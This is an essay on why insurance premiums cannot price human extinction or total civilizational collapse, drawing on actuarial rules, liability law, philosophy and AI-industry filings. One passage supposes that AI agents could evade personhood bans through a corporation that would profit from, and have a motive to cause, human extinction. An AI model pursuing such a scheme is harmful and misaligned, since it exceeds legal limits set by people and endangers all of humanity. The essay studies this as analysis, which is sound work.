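# Why insurance cannot price human extinction or total civilizational collapse

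## What an insurance premium pays for, and the argument in outline

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes on someone else's risk of loss in return for a premium, a payment fixed in advance. The insurer sells the same contract to many people. Most of them suffer no loss in a given year, and their premiums pay for the losses of those who do.

Insurance works for house fires and car crashes and, with help from governments, for nuclear accidents. It does not work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim, enforce it or pay it. An insurer could still charge for extinction cover, but the charge would not be a price for the risk. The same is largely true if some people survive but no court, currency or insurer functions.

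### What goes into a premium

If 1,000 homeowners each own a $200,000 house that has a 1% chance of being destroyed by fire this year, each owner will probably lose nothing but might lose $200,000. An insurer that covers all 1,000 can expect about ten fires and $2 million in claims. Divided among the owners, that comes to $2,000 each, or 1% of $200,000. This is the fair premium, which covers only the expected claims.

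An insurer that charged only the fair premium would soon fail, because ten fires is an average and some years bring more. If the fires are independent, fewer than one year in 200 will bring more than 19, but a year with 19 would cost $3.8 million, nearly twice what the insurer had collected. It needs capital to survive such a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring businesses that use AI agents, reports that regulators in Europe and the United States typically base capital requirements on a loss about that rare. Investors want a return on that capital, and the insurer must also pay people to sell policies and check claims. So it adds a margin, say $600, and charges $2,600.

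Actuaries, who calculate premiums, have written this down as a professional rule. The first principle in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) is that a rate "is an estimate of the expected value of future costs". The costs it lists include claims, the expense of settling them, administration and the cost of capital. The society rescinded the statement in 2020 and reinstated it in 2021 as a reference for rates under US regulation.

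Every item on that list is a cost to the insurer. The homeowner's loss affects the premium only so far as it becomes a claim that the insurer pays. Policy limits make this easy to see. A policy limit is the most an insurer must pay under a policy, however large the loss. If the fire policy has a limit of $150,000, the fair premium drops from $2,000 to $1,500, although the house is worth as much as before and is just as likely to burn. As a formula:

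premium = (probability of the event × payment the insurer would make) + margin

If a policy covers several kinds of event, the insurer adds up the first term for each. The payment is the loss or the policy limit, whichever is smaller.

### Liability insurance and the incentive to take care

Fire and life insurance are first-party insurance, which pays the policyholder or a named beneficiary for their own loss. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to others for harming them, so it requires a victim with a legal claim. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to victims of torts, the civil wrongs for which courts award damages.

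Liability premiums can also change how a company behaves. Imagine a chemical company with assets of $50 million and a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm to its neighbours. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay the full court award, and the amount it could not pay does not deter it. Suppose a safety system would halve the chance of the accident and cost $1 million a year. It would spare the neighbours $5 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $250,000, so the company does not buy it.

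Now suppose the law requires the company to carry $1 billion of liability cover. The fair premium is $10 million, and installing the safety system lowers it to $5 million. The company installs the system to save money. According to Trout, premiums that track risk spread expected losses over time, so a company starts paying for them before any accident happens.

This works only if the insurer can observe the precaution and lower the premium for it, and if the law compels the purchase, since a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring debts it would never pay. Insurance also creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when someone else bears the loss. According to Trout, insurance can increase or reduce care overall, depending on whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. The environmental studies he cites give strong evidence that judgment-proof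 companies take too little care, and indicate that compulsory insurance can help. Those studies concern accidents after which courts and insurers kept operating normally.

A policy limit lowers the premium but also weakens the incentive for safety, because harm above the limit doesn't affect the premium. With a limit of $100 million, the chemical company's fair premium is $1 million, and the safety system cuts it by $500,000. Together with the $250,000 that the company saves on its own account, the total saving is $750,000, so the system is still not worth $1 million to it.

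### Three outcomes to keep apart

Discussions of global catastrophe often put very different outcomes under one heading. For insurance three of them matter:

- Extinction is the death of every human being, with no descendants left.
- Total civilizational collapse means that some people survive, but no courts, currency or insurers function anywhere.
- Survivable loss of control means that people live on, but AI systems or a small group using them decide humanity's future.

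Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar division into extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent disempowerment, and they warn that evidence for one is not evidence for another. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and a large, healthy population could permanently lose all say over its future. They define collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilization, and their main question is whether survivors could ever rebuild. An insurer's concern is narrower, because if nobody can hear or pay a claim, the policy is worthless to the people then alive, even if their great-grandchildren set up new courts.

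Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction as the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, but they note that some analyses allow for a civilization carried on by human descendants or other successors. The words "with no descendants left" rule out surviving descendants, who might conceivably honour an old claim if they had courts of their own.

"Loss of control" needs the qualifier "survivable" because writers on AI use the phrase for very different degrees of disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and notes that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and adds that even an irrecoverable loss of control will not always end in extinction.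 *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reserves its most severe grade, "strict" loss of control, for maximally severe and permanent events such as extinction. Someone who asks whether "loss of control" is insurable could therefore mean a disaster that billions of people survive or one that kills everyone.

These outcomes differ in how much of an insurance contract could still be carried out. After extinction there is no claimant, court or insurer. After total collapse there are people with losses, but nobody who could order or make a payment. After a survivable loss of control, courts and banks may still operate, but they might not act against whoever now holds power. An argument that insurance cannot price extinction therefore does not establish the same for a survivable loss of control.

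### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A premium is a price for a risk only if it reflects payments that the insurer could have to make should the risk come about.
2. A payment needs a claimant, a means of enforcing the claim and a solvent payer.
3. Extinction removes the claimant, the means of enforcement and the payer.
4. Therefore no premium reflects the risk of extinction.

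Premise 1 is close to the actuaries' own principle. A fire premium is a price for the risk of fire because it changes with that risk. If the yearly chance of a fire rises from 1% to 2%, the fair premium rises from $2,000 to $4,000. The payment after extinction is zero, so the expected claims are zero whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in ten. If a price is simply whatever a buyer pays, extinction cover could have one tomorrow, but that price need not be higher for a riskier company, which is what makes premiums useful to a regulator or a worried public.

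Premise 2 describes what happens after an ordinary fire. The owner files a claim, a court can order the insurer to pay if it refuses, and the insurer has the money. If any of these three conditions is missing, the owner has no assured payment. Extinction removes all three. Total civilizational collapse leaves claimants alive, but the argument still applies because no court can enforce their claims and no insurer has the money to pay them. Premise 3 is true of claimants by definition, and of courts and insurers as they now exist because people run and own them.

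Insurance premiums therefore give a company no incentive to reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose the chemical company's research also carried a small chance of causing extinction, and a safeguard would remove that chance without changing the risk of ordinary accidents. The safeguard would not reduce expected claims, so the company would save no premium by installing it. Raising the policy limit would make no difference, because nobody would be left to collect any payout. This argument covers only payments due after the event, and payments made beforehand raise separate questions.

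This reasoning is familiar in the debate about insuring AI. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes an "extreme judgment-proof problem", in which few parties, if any, would be left to hold accountable after an existential catastrophe. The finance columnist Matt Levine wrote more bluntly in his Bloomberg newsletter of 8 October, *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (Levine, 2025), that if AI wipes out humanity there will be "no humans left to sue, so nobody ...". He suggested that asking who would pay was perhaps not quite a well-formed question.

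By July 2026 the point had reached the insurance trade. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues write that "no institution can insure extinction risks", but add that covering risks correlated with extinction may help to control them. Their plan's many contributors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Not every contributor endorses every claim, and the plan introduces this one with "of course" and offers no proof. Still, the plan is meant to enlarge the market, and many contributors work for firms that sell insurance or would like to buy it, so they had little reason to concede a limit they could have argued away.

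### Two other arguments about uninsurable risk

Insurers usually give reasons other than the argument about extinction for avoiding extreme AI risks. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes the two main ones, both of which are serious. Insurers have no stable record of past losses from which to calculate a premium, and a catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer's capital and strain even the reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

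The lack of a loss record is a problem of knowledge. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an article by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the most fundamental failure as insurers' inability to see which models their customers run, for what purposes and under what controls. Companies could help close this gap by opening their systems to testing, and insurers could help by pooling incident reports. Where there is no history, someone could survey experts, as Trout proposed in 2024 for a government scheme that would charge AI developers risk-based fees.

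The shortage of capital already affects ordinary lawsuits. In October 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had found only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, against possible claims in the billions. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that the figure was disputed. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think private insurers could just about bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses they look to governments, citing the American scheme for nuclear accidents, in which ordinary insurance covers roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest.

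Standard tests of insurability reflect the same two worries. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six criteria, including that insurers can assess the probability and severity of a loss and that the largest possible loss has a bound. The criteria do not include the survival of somebody to pay, which is a safe assumption for nearly everything that people insure.

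Insurance could not price extinction even if an insurer knew every probability exactly and had unlimited capital. Such an insurer could cover an earthquake that had a 0.1% chance of striking this year and would do $10 trillion of damage, a policy no real company could write. The fair premium would be $10 billion, and the survivors would be paid if the earthquake struck. If the same insurer covered extinction, also at 0.1%, its expected claims would be zero because nobody would be left to receive a payment.

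## Whether anyone would be left to claim

Insurance law has a long list of people who can collect when the policyholder cannot. Who they are depends on the type of policy.

### Who can claim

A life policy pays when the insured person dies, so somebody else has to collect. The buyer names a beneficiary, often a spouse, and may add a contingent beneficiary, who collects if the first is dead. If neither is alive, the money normally goes to the insured's estate and then to whoever inherits it.

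A property policy pays the owner for damage to a house or factory. If the owner dies in the fire that caused the damage, the claim becomes part of the estate and the heirs receive the money.

Liability claims come first from injured people, who sue for their own losses. If a victim dies, the estate can usually sue for what the victim suffered before death, and close relatives can sue for wrongful death to recover their own losses. The South Dakota Legislature's *Relatives for whose benefit action brought* reserves wrongful death actions for the benefit of the spouse and children or, if there are none, the parents and next of kin. New Mexico's statute, reproduced in Justia's *Personal representative to bring action; damages; distribution of proceeds* (2024), directs juries to consider the surviving party's financial loss. Wisconsin's, available from FindLaw, also allows relatives up to $350,000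 for the loss of an adult's companionship.

### When the insured and the beneficiary die together

Stanley Janus and his wife, Theresa, both died in the Tylenol poisonings of 1982. Theresa was the beneficiary of Stanley's life insurance policy, and his mother was the contingent beneficiary. The insurer concluded that Theresa had outlived Stanley, so it paid her estate. The San Fernando Valley Bar Association's *Survivorship Rules* (2024) recounts that Stanley's mother then sued, arguing that the couple had died simultaneously and that the money was hers, and lost. According to *Short-Term Survivorship*, if a beneficiary provably outlives the insured by even a moment, the proceeds go to the beneficiary's estate unless the policy provides otherwise.

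American states have adopted rules to prevent such lawsuits. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Simultaneous deaths*, if the evidence doesn't show that the insured and the beneficiary died at different times, the insurer pays as if the insured had lived longer, so the money doesn't go to the beneficiary's estate. Many states also treat people who die within 120 hours of each other as having died simultaneously. According to *Simultaneous Death Rules in Arizona*, that rule would have reversed the Janus result, and Stanley's mother would have collected.

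If no beneficiary is alive and the estate has no heirs, the state is last in line to inherit, as the Michigan Legislature's *No taker; effect* (1998) provides. West Virginia normally requires an heir to outlive the dead person by 120 hours, but the West Virginia Legislature's *Requirement that heir survive decedent for one hundred twenty hours* (1992) drops this requirement if it would send the estate to the state. An heir who lived only an hour longer could then inherit.

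If everyone dies, there is no contingent beneficiary and no next heir. An estate is only property and debts, and it can do nothing without a person to administer it. The state would have no officials to accept the money and no citizens to spend it on. The rules for who receives the money all determine which survivor, or which survivor's government, gets it, so they do not apply if nobody survives.

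### Hard cases

Extinction need not kill everyone at once, and a catastrophe that looked like extinction might leave a few people alive.

A woman who survives in a bunker after a pandemic has killed everyone else may have valid claims, for example as the beneficiary of her husband's life policy. Humanity is not yet extinct, but civilization has totally collapsed, so she has no way to collect. When she dies, humanity becomes extinct, and nobody is left to claim for her death.

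A self-sufficient settlement on Mars is a harder test, because it could have its own courts and an insurer with assets there. A settler could insure against the loss of family and property on Earth, and the insurer could pay the claim. But it would pay only if settlers survived, in which case humanity would not be extinct. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth, and a 50% chance that such a catastrophe also reaches Mars. The chance of a payout is then 0.05%, so the fair premium for $1 million of cover is $500. If the chance that the catastrophe reaches Mars rises to 90%, extinction becomes nearly twice as likely, but the fair premium falls to $100.

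Naming a beneficiary that might outlive humanity, such as whales, would not solve the problem, because a person would still have to claim the money. The policy could pay into a trust, in which a trustee holds property for the benefit of others, set up to protect whales. A trust can last longer than any one person, and a court can appoint a new trustee if one dies. But trustees are people or companies that people run, so after human extinction there would be no one to appoint.

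The law currently prevents an AI system from filing the claim itself. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), AI systems are not legal persons under US law, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho's law, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to artificial intelligence along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". But AI Frontiers notes that such laws do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation, so AI agents might be able to get round them by running a company that is itself a legal person.

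Such a company could outlast humanity. If AI-run courts and insurers also survived, extinction cover could pay out, and its fair premium would rise with the chance of extinction. So the claim that extinction removes every claimant depends partly on present law and institutions. But the payment would not compensate any human, and a company that could collect on human extinction would have a motive to cause it. Insurance law guards against similar dangers by requiring an insurable interest, meaning that the buyer must stand to lose from the event. An AI-run company with human customers might meet that requirement, but the insurer would then be pricing the company's lost sales.

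If a chemical made everyone permanently infertile, extinction would take about a century, so there would still be people to make claims for decades. Courts and insurers could operate normally for much of that time. People could sue the manufacturer, and its liability insurer would pay them. The manufacturer's premium would therefore reflect the risk of causing extinction in this way, which would give the company some financial reason to avoid it.

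However, the premium would depend on the injuries to living people. A chemical that sterilized 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million fertile, and humanity could recover. If each victim received the same award, a chemical that sterilized everyone would cost the insurer only about 1% more. Courts might add something for the hardship of growing old without a younger generation to care for them, but that too is a loss to people already alive. The children who would otherwise have been born could not sue. The law sometimes provides for people who do not yet exist, as when a will leaves money to future grandchildren, but they have to be born before they can collect it.

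Suppose astronomers confirm that an asteroid will hit Earth in two years and kill everyone. A policy that pays $100,000 on confirmation could pay while its holders are still alive. Many life insurance policies already do something similar for terminal illness, paying part of the death benefit early once a doctor certifies that the insured has only a year or two to live. If the insurer could afford to pay everyone at once, people might be able to buy something they wanted in their last two years.

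This policy insures against the announcement. If the yearly chance of such an asteroid is one in a million, and astronomers would spot half of them in time, the fair premium is 5 cents. A telescope that let them spot every one would double the premium to 10 cents. Yet the telescope would not make extinction more likely, and it might make it less likely by giving engineers time to deflect the asteroid. If they succeeded, the policyholders would survive and keep the payout.

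The premise that no one would be left to claim therefore holds fully for sudden extinction. If extinction is slow or foreseen, insurers could pay living people for their own losses, such as infertility or a shortened life, but they could never pay the people who would have been born later.

### Why a missing claimant does not mean a missing loss

Even if nobody could claim for extinction, people could still have lost something, as ordinary deaths show. Suppose a careless driver in South Dakota kills two men, one with a wife and two children and the other with no living relatives. The driver's insurer may owe the first man's family a large sum for wrongful death. Nobody can benefit from such an action for the second man, although he lost his life too. The payments differ because they compensate survivors. For the same reason, a single person with no dependants may have no use for life insurance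 but still takes care when crossing the road.

Extinction leaves no survivors to compensate, so the payment is zero however much the dead have lost. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls this kind of harm, which courts cannot make good, "practically non-compensable".

Some philosophers have denied that the dead lose anything. Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, argued that death is nothing to us, because good and evil require awareness and "when death is come, we are not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his reasoning, which in outline goes as follows:

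1. Only experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves.
2. Death is not an experience.
3. Something that is not an experience can be bad for a person only by causing bad experiences.
4. Death does not cause the dead person to have any experiences.
5. Therefore death is not bad for the person who dies.

If this is right, a sudden and painless extinction would harm nobody. The argument is only about being dead, so dying could still be bad if it is painful. The argument also applies equally to every death, so it would mean that a painless murder does not harm the victim. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has reason to think one of the premises is false.

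Many philosophers reject premise 3. Thomas Nagel pointed out in 1970 that something can be bad for us by preventing good things. Someone who is unconscious during a joyful occasion is worse off for missing it, even though this causes no pain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Hilda dies painlessly at 25 but would otherwise have had 25 more good years followed by five bad ones. Her life as a whole is worse than if she had lived to 55, so death has harmed her. This view, called the deprivation account, also implies that death can be good for someone who would otherwise have faced years of misery.

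Epicureans can ask when Hilda is worse off. Before she dies she has not yet lost anything, and afterwards she no longer exists. Some defenders of the deprivation account have tried to find a time when she is worse off, but they may not need one. Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, accepts that there is no time at which death harms you but denies that death is therefore harmless. Hilda's death is bad because of how two whole lives compare, and that comparison does not require a time at which she is worse off.

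A harder objection to the deprivation account is that people miss out on many good things without being harmed. Most of us would have had better lives as geniuses, but we do not usually think that our ordinary intelligence harms us. Nagel suggested that missing a good thing is a misfortune only if having it was a realistic possibility. This limit is rather vague, but more years of life are a realistic possibility for most people now alive. On the deprivation account, sudden extinction would therefore harm billions of people, and none of them would be able to make a claim.

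### People who would never exist

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born, but it is much less clear that this harms or wrongs anyone. The deprivation account compares a person's life with the longer life that person could have had, and someone never conceived has no life to compare. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton reports the common objection that we have reason to make people happy, "not to make happy people".

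Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. She follows T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle must come from individuals and concern what it would mean for them. Finneron-Burns argues that people who are never created bear no burden, so there is no one with an objection to consider.

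Her argument resembles the one about insurance, because both start from the absence of anyone to complain. Derek Parfit used the name "No Complainants Claim" for the general idea that an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs someone who exists or will exist. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply with an idea from Parfit's last work, that existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. On this view, if we do not create someone who would have had a good life, we have not made that person worse off, but we have failed to give them a benefit. They think we can owe possible people a justification, because people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens.

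This reply must account for how many possible people there are. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses a third child she could have had but didn't. Few parents believe they have wronged such a child. Almost anything we do also affects who is later conceived. Finneron-Burns has objected that if non-existence were a burden, even everyday activities would be wrong because they prevent certain people from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid treating non-existence as a burden, and they argue that the claims of possible people need not be equivalent to those of existing people. That makes their view easier to accept, but it also makes the loss from extinction depend heavily on how much weight those weaker claims have.

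Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our forebears, who gave up lives and livelihoods for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence. She also doubts that we are obliged to do something because it would make a sacrifice more worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard have replied that making a sacrifice for someone entrusts them with a duty to get as much value from it as possible. If they are right, extinction's victims include people who died long before it, who could no more collect an insurance payment than the unborn could.

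An insurer would not need to settle this dispute, since it would pay nothing on either view. Both sides treat extinction as a loss, since Finneron-Burns counts the pain and death of existing people as reasons against it, but they disagree about how much the unborn add to that loss.

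## Whether a court or a solvent payer would remain

A living victim can collect only if a court can order payment and somebody has the money. Weil explained his term "practically non-compensable" to the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. It covers harm for which victims cannot bring a lawsuit or cannot collect the judgment, and he put three kinds of disaster under it:

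- extinction, which leaves nobody to sue
- harm so disruptive that the legal system stops working
- harm so large that neither the company responsible nor its insurers could pay the award.

Weil illustrates an award too large to collect with a company that kills a million people. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, which is the sum people will trade for a small change in their risk of death, divided by that change. At that rate, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. As Weil understands it, insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, enough to pay for 1,000 deaths. Courts tend to award somewhat less per death, but the total would still exceed the policy limit.

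A rich company could add its own money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. If Anthropic could spend all of that on victims, at about $10 million per death, it would run out after about 13,000 deaths.

The limit on what companies can insure may rise. In his paper, Weil set it at $1 trillion, a hundred times the largest policies he knows of, and he told Filan that the true figure is an open question. A $1 trillion policy could pay for 100,000 deaths. Larger policies would not help if there were no people left or no courts to enforce them.

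### Claims without courts

In a total civilizational collapse, the legal system no longer works. Suppose a pandemic kills most people, and a surviving farmer's house then burns down. His $200,000 fire policy still entitles him to payment for the loss. But the insurer's staff are dead or scattered, no judge can order the company to pay, and dollars no longer buy anything, so the policy is worthless.

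The insurer's reserves would not help a surviving policyholder. Insurers keep most of their money in bonds and shares, which are claims on governments and companies. If those governments and companies no longer exist, the bonds and shares are worthless, so a fund set aside for a global collapse would probably lose its value when the collapse came. An insurer could hold grain and tools instead, but somebody would have to guard them and distribute them to policyholders.

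A hundred families could try to insure themselves by filling a bunker with food and agreeing that anyone who loses a home after a collapse may draw on it. This would be saving if each family took out only what it put in, and insurance if guards gave more to the families that lost more. The fair contribution to such insurance would rise with the chance of collapse. But the guards would be acting as a court and an insurer, so the collapse would not be total, at least inside the bunker. The contribution would also reflect only what the bunker could provide, such as a year's food, and would leave out most of what the families had lost.

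### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis of people and companies that cannot pay for the harm they do in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). The chemical company with $50 million in assets and a 1% yearly chance of doing $1 billion of harm is an example. If a company spends *x* on safety, and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident that does harm *h*, the best level of spending for society is the one that minimises

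x + p(x) × h

A company with assets *y* cannot lose more than *y*, so it minimises

x + p(x) × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

When *y* is much smaller than *h*, the company spends too little on safety.

How much a company must own before liability gives it enough reason to invest in safety depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the accidents it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The chemical company's safety system costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of an accident. Under strict liability, the system saves the company an average of 0.5% of its assets a year, so only a company with more than $200 million would buy it. Under a negligence rule, a company that installs the system owes nothing even if an accident happens, provided that courts accept the system as reasonable care.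 This saves it an average of 1% of its assets a year, so a company with just over $100 million would buy it. A negligence rule can therefore deter some companies that are too poor to be deterred by strict liability, although the company with $50 million would still not buy the system.

Neither rule deters a company from risking extinction, because no court could collect the award afterward. The company's expected payment is zero whether it has $50 million or $50 trillion.

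The company's managers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. Weil accepts this but doubts that fear of their own deaths would make them as careful as the loss of eight billion people and all future civilization would warrant. A manager might accept a one in 10,000 chance of dying in return for great wealth, as some mountaineers accept worse odds to reach a summit. If the same gamble puts everyone at risk, the expected number of deaths is 800,000.

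When a company cannot pay, people usually turn to the government. After Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma in 2005, the US government spent about $117 billion and insurers paid about $72 billion. As Trout points out, a government cannot credibly promise to withhold relief after a major disaster, so it always bears some of the risk. This gives it a financial reason to make industries contribute in advance.

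However, Trout adds in a footnote that this reason does not apply to existential risks, because "governments are also judgment-proof in the face of such risks". A treasury that expects to spend $100 billion after an earthquake can save money by making buildings safer. It would spend nothing after extinction, so preventing extinction saves it nothing. Governments have much better reasons to prevent extinction, but a finance ministry that considered only its own future spending would miss them, as an insurer would.

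### Why capital rules leave out rare disasters

The European Union's capital rules for insurers, Solvency II, use a one-in-200-year standard. An insurer must hold enough capital to cover the loss it has a 0.5% chance of exceeding in the coming year. The requirement does not depend on how far losses might exceed that amount.

Suppose an insurer has a 99.6% chance of losing no more than $100 million in a given year and a 0.4% chance of losing $100 billion. Capital of $100 million would meet the standard, and would still meet it if the rare disaster cost $1 trillion.

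It is sensible to limit how much capital insurers must hold, since extra capital raises premiums. If 200 insurers face unrelated risks and each has a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, about one fails per year on average, and the others can help pay its customers. But if all 200 have insured against the same disaster, they may all survive for many years and then fail together, as could easily happen in a global catastrophe.

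The standard does require capital for some rare events. An insurer that covers ten unrelated disasters, each with a one in 1,000 chance of happening this year, has about a 1% chance of facing at least one, so it must hold capital for one. Switzerland's rules would capture more rare events because they use the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which is about $40 billion for the insurer with the 0.4% chance of losing $100 billion.

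Stricter rules would therefore help the victims of very large disasters if courts and financial markets survived. They would do nothing about extinction. An insurer would pay no claims afterward, so covering extinction would add nothing to the capital required under either measure.

### Sharing losses after a nuclear attack

A large nuclear attack might leave a country somewhere between an ordinary disaster and total collapse. Insurers have long excluded war damage from standard policies because a war can destroy many buildings at once. During the Second World War, the US government sold war damage insurance itself, through the War Damage Corporation. The American mainland suffered almost no bombing, so the scheme never had to cover a ruined city.

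In 1953, when American planners were worried about atomic bombs, the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed a scheme for insuring property against war damage in an article called "War Damage Insurance". Others soon made similar proposals. Siegelman (2002), in *A New Old Look at Terrorism Insurance*, revisited Hirshleifer's article in the light of terrorism.

Suppose such a scheme covers a country with $10 trillion of property, and an attack destroys $3 trillion of it. No insurance scheme can bring back the $3 trillion, but the government could tax the owners of the remaining $7 trillion at 30% and give the resulting $2.1 trillion to those who had lost everything. Everyone would then have 70% of what they owned before, instead of some having all of it and others nothing.

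The government would not need a fund for this, and a fund might not add much. If the government had collected $3 trillion in premiums before the attack, it could pay every claim in full, but the country would have no more bricks, fuel or builders than it would without the fund. People would bid up the prices of what was left. Savings held abroad are an exception, because the government could use them to buy goods from countries that had escaped the attack.

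Collecting premiums in advance could still encourage companies to build away from likely targets, if the owner of a factory next to a naval base had to pay more than the owner of one in the countryside. Promises of free government aid do the opposite, because they reduce what an owner loses by building in a dangerous place.

All this requires much of the state to survive. Officials have to know who owned what, or find some way to decide. They need tax collectors, courts or tribunals to settle disputes, and money that people will accept. During the Cold War the Federal Reserve stored billions of dollars in cash in a bunker at Culpeper, Virginia, to supply banks after an attack. The government must also be able to make people pay. A farming region that had escaped the bombs might not want to hand over 30% of its property to strangers in distant cities, and a weakened government might be unable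 to force it to.

The payments also shrink as the damage grows. If an attack destroys 90% of the country's property, equal sharing leaves everyone with 10%, and if it destroys 99%, they have 1%. Well before losses reached 99%, the government would probably be unable to share anything, and payments would stop. A war damage premium could therefore reflect only the risk of attacks that the state would survive.

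### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic said that insurers might also lack the expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

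Anthropic has already had a smaller shortfall, since insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

These warnings concern shortages of capital and knowledge, the obstacles insurers usually cite. Both are weaker than the impossibility of payment, because victims of a $50 billion accident could still sue and collect part of what they were owed.

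A prospectus is also weaker evidence than an actuarial study, because investors can sue a company that failed to mention an important risk, which gives its lawyers good reason to list anything that might go wrong. Still, the warning about capacity is believable, given Weil's estimate that policies top out at around $10 billion.

Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz complains that the reference is brief and in the passive voice. Someone who reads this passage alongside the one about insurance could easily conclude that extinction is just the most expensive kind of accident.

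### Why courts must act beforehand

A court cannot award damages for extinction, but it might be able to stop someone from causing it by issuing an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. Courts normally grant injunctions only if money paid later would not be an adequate remedy, and it would not be one for extinction.

It is harder to say whether a court will act on a mere risk. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) examines this question through the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border. A few people feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, but physicists expected any such black holes to evaporate at once.

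No court had ruled on the merits when Johnson wrote. Treaties make CERN, which runs the collider, immune from legal process in both host countries. In the United States, opponents sued the Department of Energy under a law that requires environmental studies for major federal projects. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction because the American government's part in the project was too small. Johnson notes that even a victory would only have paused the collider program until an environmental study was ready.

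He also explains why American courts rarely forbid people to be careless. In an ordinary negligence case, somebody has already suffered an injury, and the court decides who was at fault. If nothing has happened yet, the court must predict whether there will be an injury. Most people who want protection from future accidents go to regulators or the police instead.

But courts will sometimes act to prevent an unlikely disaster. In the 1940s a railway company in Kentucky sued to stop a coal company from removing the underground pillars that held up a mountainside above its tracks. The trial judge refused, because a landslide would hit a train only through an unlikely coincidence. In 1946 an appeals court reversed his decision, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

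Judges could not apply that sentence literally, since it would also forbid the railway from running trains. They need some level of risk below which an activity may go ahead, and setting one for extinction is very hard. If a project has a one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is eight. A court that relied only on expected deaths might therefore have to stop any project for which someone could describe a barely possible route to extinction. No judge could reliably tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a million chance. Johnson points out that the experts have interests of their own, since physicists might fear for their careers or their lives.

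On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) asked a California court to take on a similar question about AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of breaking the state's law against unfair business practices. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

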